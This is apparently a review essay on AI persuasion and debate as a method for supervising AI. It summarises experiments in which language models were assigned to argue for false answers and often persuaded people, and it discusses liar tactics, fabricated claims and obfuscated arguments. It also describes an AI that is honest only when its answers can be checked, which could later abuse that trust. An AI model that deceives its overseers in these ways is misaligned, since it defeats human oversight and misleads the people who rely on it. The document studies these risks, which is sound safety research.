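Quiz questions are a better test than conspiracy theories of how far knowledge protects people from false explanations, because few people can check a conspiracy theory against what they know. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for persuading them. The persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random.

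Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for in 88.6% of cases when that answer was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For paid human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, and its lead was larger when it was deceiving people.

The gap between 88.6% and 45.7% overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because most quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised that by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a falsehood. The paid humans changed it by 7.8 points in each direction.

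Deceptive explanations therefore changed slightly more answers than truthful ones, but there were also many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Out of 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without help, and a truthful Claude corrected 12 of them on balance, or roughly 40%. About 70 would have been right, and a deceptive Claude spoiled 15 of them, or just over 20%. By this measure, the truth was about twice as persuasive. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the figures were roughly 34% and 23%. One likely reason the truth was more persuasive is that many of the people with the right answer knew why it was right.

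Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked at the effect of confidence more directly in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. For example, if someone in a canoe on a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, does the water level in the pool go up or down? (It goes down.) The questions were so hard that people did no better than chance.

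Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another person in the fourth. The researchers assigned the assistant an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record of being right always, half the time or never, though not every experiment included all three. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to its answer.

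In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about, and true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. In Experiment 1, the assistant persuaded participants 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% of the time when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant, drawn from all four experiments. They left out conversations where the AI's record could have been confused with the truth of its current answer. The table gives their statistical estimates of how often people switched.

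| Participant's confidence beforehand | Switched from a wrong answer to the truth | Switched from the right answer to a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

The truth's advantage at high confidence comes mostly from people who were already confident in the correct answer. Even so, an AI arguing for a falsehood changed the minds of 60% of people who were 90% sure of the correct answer.

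The advantage also seems to depend on conversation. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer. When these participants disagreed with the message in the first four rounds and nobody told them the correct answers, they switched to true answers 25% of the time and to false ones 32% of the time. In full conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. Talking may help because people can ask questions that are hard to answer with a false explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the assistants giving true answers in these rounds had also been right all along.

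Some of the truth's advantage came from AIs conceding when they had been assigned a false answer. They conceded in 8% of the conversations where they were defending a falsehood, and in only one of 1,467 where they were defending the truth. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. When the AI had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it conceded 54% of the time. Without the conceded conversations, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance, though the effect of confidence remains.

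GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The earlier model had conceded in 4.6% of its conversations defending a falsehood, excluding those on the sourdough question, which Jones and colleagues dropped before testing GPT-5. More capable models may therefore be better at sustaining false explanations, which would remove one source of the truth's advantage.

People are worse than AI systems at sustaining a lie. In Experiment 4, human persuaders won 65% of the final conversations when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%. The humans did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected themselves. This fits the suspicion that the honest side did well in OpenAI's cat-and-dog game partly because people find it hard to lie on the spot.

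If true explanations are more persuasive than false ones only when the judge is confident, that advantage is of limited use for supervising advanced AI, because people need the supervision most on questions they cannot answer. Even in these experiments, participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

### Learning whom to trust

A person who cannot judge an explanation might still be able to judge whether its source is reliable. The table shows how often participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four. "Feedback" means the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation.

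| Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied much less on an AI that had misled them four times. Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance. The last two rows describe people who were talked out of a correct answer, because every AI in Experiment 3 argued for a falsehood in the fifth conversation, even those with a perfect record.

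Participants without feedback often resisted false answers in the early conversations, when they felt sure of their own, but they didn't become more suspicious of the AI afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt confident enough to keep their answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

Nobody can supply this feedback for the questions debate is meant to handle, because nobody has the answers. If an overseer tested an AI on questions with known answers and trusted it on the rest, an AI that is honest only when someone can check its answers would pass and could later abuse that trust. The always-right AI in Experiment 1 earned its record in roughly this way, and it then persuaded 96% of the people it tried to mislead.

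Recognising that a source is unreliable does not always stop people from following its advice. After the experiment with feedback, participants rated the always-wrong AI's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had taken its advice in the last conversation. They thought it about equally likely that the AI had been lying or making mistakes.

Liu and colleagues found some signs that people can learn without being told they have been misled. Over the ten questions, quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but not significantly less likely when it argued for right ones. If they had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they afterwards followed its advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. These quiz takers may have been more watchful because, unlike Jones and colleagues'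 participants, they earned money for correct answers.

### What makes a false explanation convincing

An AI can mislead people just by asserting something, without explaining it. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of the assertion from that of the explanation. The 1,192 American participants saw either news headlines or trivia and rated each item from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called the item true or false, with or without a short explanation written by GPT-3, and participants could revise their rating.

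Calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Calling a true headline false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the verdict alone changed belief more than twice as much as the explanation did.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. These differences may overstate how much more persuasive the deceptive explanations were, because they had more room to change ratings if people's first ratings tended to be right. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three.

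One of the published trivia examples also contains a mistake. It treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although black boxes are in fact orange. This does not affect the main results, which concern headlines, but it raises some doubt about how carefully the researchers checked their material.

Faulty logic made deceptive explanations less effective. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not support the AI's verdict. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. Readers can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow even if they don't know the facts, but this doesn't help them when the explanation invents a fact that would prove the conclusion if it were true.

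The number of claims also seems to matter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The study cannot measure a truth advantage, because political opinions are not simply true or false, but it can show how accuracy changes when a model becomes more persuasive.

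The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from under 10 checkable claims per conversation to more than 25, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

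Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The method made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

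False claims may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But Costello and colleagues' comparison of frontier models also suggests that false claims aren't what persuades people. Gemini's share of false claims was more than twice Claude's, yet Gemini changed beliefs less.

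If readers cannot tell true claims from false ones, a false claim is as useful to a persuader as a true one. A system that needs 25 supporting claims but has only 15 true ones can then make its argument more persuasive by inventing the other ten.

An AI's style may also affect how persuasive it is. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the paid humans, and part of its advantage seemed to come from words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In Jones and colleagues' conversations, flattery in an AI's first message was associated with greater success later. Neither study varied these features at random, so they may not be the cause.

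### How far a careful judge might do better

Most of these conversations were very short, lasting 1.2 minutes on average in Jones and colleagues' first experiment and typically 5 to 10 minutes in Costello and colleagues' studies. Jones and colleagues also forbade participants to look anything up, as did Liu and colleagues. A judge with more time and access to sources would presumably catch more fabrications, at least where the sources contain the answer.

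The participants were students or people recruited online, with no training as judges, and Jones and colleagues did not pay theirs for accuracy. It is unclear what kind of training would help. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Danry and colleagues did not find that people who scored higher on a test of whether they question their first answer were better at resisting deceptive explanations. In their study, people who thought they knew a topic well were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

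Conspiracy theories are also an imperfect stand-in for false explanations in general. In Costello and colleagues' fact-check, 91% of the chosen theories were rated false and only 2% true, so the AI arguing for the truth was nearly always defending the official account against a more surprising story. An honest AI explaining an unexpected scientific result would have to defend the more surprising account. Popular conspiracy theories also have arguments that people have developed over years, while a system defending a new falsehood would have to invent its own.

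Another difficulty is that a model's true answers are usually the ones it would have given anyway. Jones and colleagues point out that the apparent advantage of true answers could partly be an advantage of the model's own answers. If so, that part would disappear on questions where the model's own answer is wrong.

AI systems have become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive on social and political issues. The consultancy conditions in debate experiments are closer to a judge's real task, because the consultant usually has evidence the judge lacks.

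## Whether an opposing AI helps the judge reject the false answer

A single AI can talk people out of correct answers, including some they feel sure of. To measure how much an opponent helps, researchers have compared debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, and with the judge's answer before hearing any arguments. Unless otherwise stated, the debaters were people or language models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts.

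### Debates about a hidden text

The first experiments in ordinary language found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write a convincing argument for a right answer and another for a wrong one. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the full text. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did no better than without any arguments.

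Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, with debaters mostly from New York University's debate team. Their judges started close to 50% and chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. These judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, and they learned the right answer after each session, any of which may explain the better result. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

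Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. More skilful debaters should miss less, which would make debate more accurate, but more skilful consultants should be better at obscuring evidence, which would make consultancy less accurate.

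*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models and the same kind of hidden story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

### Why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters of varying skill. Some wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. As debaters became better at winning verdicts, those arguing for the right answer improved more than those arguing for the wrong one, and the judge became more accurate. In consultancy, the extra skill mainly helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge became less accurate.

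This result may depend on the verified quotations, the only quotations the judge was told to trust. The stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and longer ones, so choosing the most persuasive draft partly meant choosing the one with the best evidence. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, judges became less accurate because the dishonest side could lie more easily. They acknowledge that without verified evidence a debater could invent an alternative story, and a judge who had not read the original could not detect it. A debater defending a fabricated explanation often faces a judge who cannot check it.

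Khan and colleagues' models had also received training that encourages honesty, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this problem by using the most plausible wrong answers and adjusting the instructions, but they leave open whether debate would work with a deceptive model.

Kenton and colleagues looked for the same effect on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debaters were again more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. But on the questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, and more persuasive debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate.

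Debate also helped less on these questions. GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate when judging a debate than when answering alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged debates between copies of itself, were both more accurate alone. Much of debate's success in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from giving judges information about a story they had not read. Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation: developers train models to answer questions directly but seldom to judge debates.

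### People who already have an opinion

Outside these experiments, judges often start with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged the truth of claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. They answered before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The AIs had scientific sources to cite.

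Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about 7 points. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges, at 15 points, because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics the lead was 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Debaters were freer to make up facts in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study of human and AI judges, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about science and technology. One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unworkable. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other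 debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't really exist.

The study had 507 human judges in five conditions. Among the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, however, rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

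Adding an opposing AI made people more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. In debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who started with the right one (11%). Guessing again could have improved the group's accuracy, which started below 50%, but people who were guessing would have abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones. In consultancy, where one AI argued alone, 41% of those who started wrong switched and 44% of those who started right, so the AI was about as likely to talk people out of a right answer as a wrong one.

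In both studies, the opponent helped mainly by making judges far less likely to abandon a right answer than they were after consultancy. Judges corrected wrong answers about as often in both formats. Among Rahman and colleagues' least confident judges, 12% of those who started out right switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 41% after consultancy. Among the most confident, the figures were 13% and 27%.

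The table compares the four experiments in which people judged both debate and consultancy and debate had an advantage.

| Experiment | Accuracy before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (hidden story, human debaters) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (hidden story, AI debaters) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues (COVID-19 claims) | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
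| Carro and colleagues (science and technology) | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Debate scored 9 or 10 points higher than consultancy each time. In the experiments with a hidden story, however, even a consultant who was wrong half the time gave judges useful quotations. In the other two experiments, consultancy did not help, and judges were still wrong after 30% to 42% of debates.

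Debate also left most people who started with a misconception siding with the false account. Carro and colleagues first asked a broader question about each topic, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Among people who got this wrong, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% after a debate.

Judges' confidence was more informative after debate than after consultancy, in which they hear only one AI. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have done better by always answering 50%. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right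 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same sample. An overseer could accept only the confident verdicts, but that would leave many questions undecided.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several people judge better than one. After the judging, they put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the second of which was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

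Discussion did not help in the same way. In another condition, small groups read a debate and then talked about it for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight AI models they considered less capable than the debaters. The table shows how often each model was right when the researchers had not told it to hold a particular belief.

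| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little to add. Another problem was that the three small models favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the honest debater's argument came first and 42% when it came second.

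Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the general topic so that they would start out wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so these results may partly reflect which instruction each model followed.

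Rahman and colleagues had better results with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters also knew those details. The participants were right in 70.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without an assigned background in 69.8%. Carro and colleagues suggest the two studies' results may differ because the assigned beliefs overrode the models' existing knowledge to different degrees.

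One of Carro and colleagues' results suggests that wrong positions can sometimes be more persuasive than right ones. They had AI judges discuss each debate in panels of three or seven. They told some judges to hold the true general belief and the rest to hold the false one, so that one side always had one more judge than the other. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.8% of the outnumbered judges on the true side gave up a right answer during the discussion, while 17.7% of those on the false side gave up a wrong one. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

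Panels drawn from five different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, 11.1% of outnumbered judges who had the right answer gave it up, compared with 27.8% of those who had the wrong answer. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not help the panels of identical judges. Requiring three identical judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

This is weak evidence that falsehood is more persuasive. The difference within the uniform panels was not statistically significant, though the contrast between uniform and mixed panels of seven was significant. The judges on the false side may also have stuck more firmly to their assigned belief for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the researchers cannot tell whether the different models or the personas caused the contrast.

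### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tries to explain why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In its version of debate, one model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

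The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low score even if most solutions are correct. The table shows how many points the judge gained when a critic took part, and how often a review of the transcripts found that the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

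| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
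| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions but remained significant.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The model must be better at checking solutions than at writing them, and the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The first condition held in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so it isn't enough on its own. In those two pairings, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge.

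The judge must also check what the critic claims. If the critic says that a program fails on a particular input, for example, a good judge works through the program with that input to see whether it does. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairings often just summarised the disagreement, and they did less checking of their own with a critic than without one.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so we can't tell whether each condition matters separately. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. In those three, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. A judge could get that close by just believing the critic, although the transcripts suggest that these judges did check. Believing the critic was fairly safe here because no critic had instructions to deceive, but a judge who didn't check would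 have no protection against a dishonest critic.

Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and one critique reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not make AI judges more accurate. The original case for debate depends on longer exchanges, in which an honest debater traces a lie to a detail the judge can check, but these experiments do not show that happening. Longer exchanges may matter more with skilled human debaters, since the judge had ended the debate too early in a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues studied.

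### Debaters who must lie and debaters who choose

In most of these experiments, the debater with the wrong answer did not choose it, which may have made that debater an unusually weak liar. Khan and colleagues' models often conceded, and people assigned the wrong side were often slower to write their arguments. Michael and colleagues had to hide how long each debater took so that the delay would not reveal who was lying.

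A model assigned the false answer has to defend it even when the question is easy. When a model chooses its own side, its wrong answers will usually be on harder questions, where the mistake may be sincere and harder for the judge to spot. Experiments with assigned sides could therefore make false arguments look easier to reject than they would be in practice.

Kenton and colleagues examined this using the sessions in which a model was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. These answers were right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text and 84% of the text-only questions without one. When a consultant argued for its own answer, the judge was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also accepted right answers somewhat less often.

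Because the model's own answer was usually right, this trade-off did not improve overall accuracy. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with a consultant who argued for its own answer than with a debate. On the other questions, debate was at best about as accurate as the consultant.

The opponent in that comparison always had to disagree, even with a right answer. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, which may explain why their judges did not face the same trade-off. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of incorrect solutions the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions the judge rejected stayed about the same. However, their proposers were trying to solve the problem, so the false explanations were honest mistakes. Neither design tests a capable model that deceives deliberately and skillfully.

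### How low a bar consultancy sets

Debate's lead in Rahman and colleagues' results depends on how often the consultant was wrong, which was half the time. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and about 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong, compared with 70% of the time after debate. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, they would be more accurate with the consultant than with debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time.

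This estimate is rough, partly because a consultant that chose its own answers would make its mistakes on harder questions. But many current models are right more than 70% of the time on such questions, so debate's lead in these experiments does not mean it would improve average accuracy in ordinary use.

The case for debate depends more on catching wrong answers. An AI that deceives people on a few important questions could be right 95% of the time and still do great harm. Approving a wrong answer also does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, as Elasky and colleagues point out, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward.

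Debate also differs from consultancy in that the judge hears a case for each answer and the two sides respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two differences by adding a condition with two consultants, one for each answer, who do not respond to each other. The models in this paper had been trained to win, unlike the others described here.

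| Condition | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounted for nearly all of debate's lead on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. The argument for debate depends on giving each side the chance to refute the other, which added 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones.

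## False arguments whose error neither debater can find

A debater can refute a false argument only by finding something wrong with it. In the experiments with a hidden story, the honest debater could search the whole story for evidence against the argument. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics questions and came across false arguments in which neither debater could identify the faulty step, though both knew the conclusion was wrong.

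### Debates about physics

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the first six months of this work. Two people who understood a physics problem well stood in for advanced AI systems. One argued for the right answer and the other for a clearly worse one, in front of a judge who found the problem confusing. Most of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

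They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes. They were looking for rules that give honesty a clear and systematic advantage, so beating a comparison condition by a few points would not have been enough. Ordinary free-text debates gave honesty no such advantage and were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

### The liars' tactics and the rules that countered them

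One problem was evasion. In a debate about an iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. To avoid answering, the liar pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections each side had dealt with.

The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Each debater makes a few short claims and objects to particular claims by the other. The next round covers only one disputed claim, and the debate keeps narrowing until the disagreement is small enough to judge. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate. By August 2020, judges had five minutes to decide that round (Barnes, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*).

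In a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Barnes explained why the judge should not choose which claim to pursue. A layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can only guess which accusation to follow, but the physicists know which mistake is real. The rules therefore let either debater give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. An honest debater regains the points on reaching the liar's mistake, but a liar who searches a sound argument finds no mistake and loses them. Without this penalty, a liar could keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from ever finishing.

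A liar can also make claims that are all true but suggest something false. For example, someone selling a cold remedy might truthfully say that 90% of users recovered within a week, without mentioning that 90% of people who didn't take it did too. An honest debater who can only attack individual claims has no way to object. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the solution, which was to add a question to each round about which answer its claims better support. The honest debater can then choose to argue about that question.

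Debates about probabilities needed their own scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano's team instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Compared with saying 98%, the liar then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

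### Cross-examining a saved copy

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, so even honest debaters were often vague, and the judge could not simply penalise vagueness. One liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. The ice alone displaces more water after the air escapes, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the air no longer displaces any. If "the iceberg" includes the air, the tub would overflow if the iceberg displaced more water, but it doesn't. The liar could switch to whichever meaning suited the part of the argument being challenged.

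Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. After each statement, the system saves a copy of the debater who made it. The opponent can later ask that copy, which has no record of the debate after that point, what the statement meant. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the answer is no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflowing. If it is yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. A copy that tries to avoid committing to either meaning has to guess which answer will help, so asking the question several times should produce a contradiction that the honest debater can show the judge.

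Saving a copy of a debater is easy with software but impossible with a person, so the researchers relied on human debaters' good faith. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debate went back to the original statement and continued from there. The researchers also proposed having a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answer in the debater's place.

### When nobody can find the flaw

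None of these rules helps when the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes had this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt further from one of two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that water would squirt further from one pipe. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

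Barnes and Christiano later called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A few flawed steps invalidate such an argument, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is too long for anyone to find them by checking steps at random. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

An obfuscated argument is a fabricated explanation, because its author has no grounds for believing it is sound. It also defeats one of the protections Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, letting each debater read the other's activations. The honest debater would learn that the liar doesn't believe the conclusion, but not where the flaw is, because the liar doesn't know either.

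### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find the two primes.

Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says that it does, reports the result of a standard test, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The liar says that it doesn't, and supports this with two claims about some number X:

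1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

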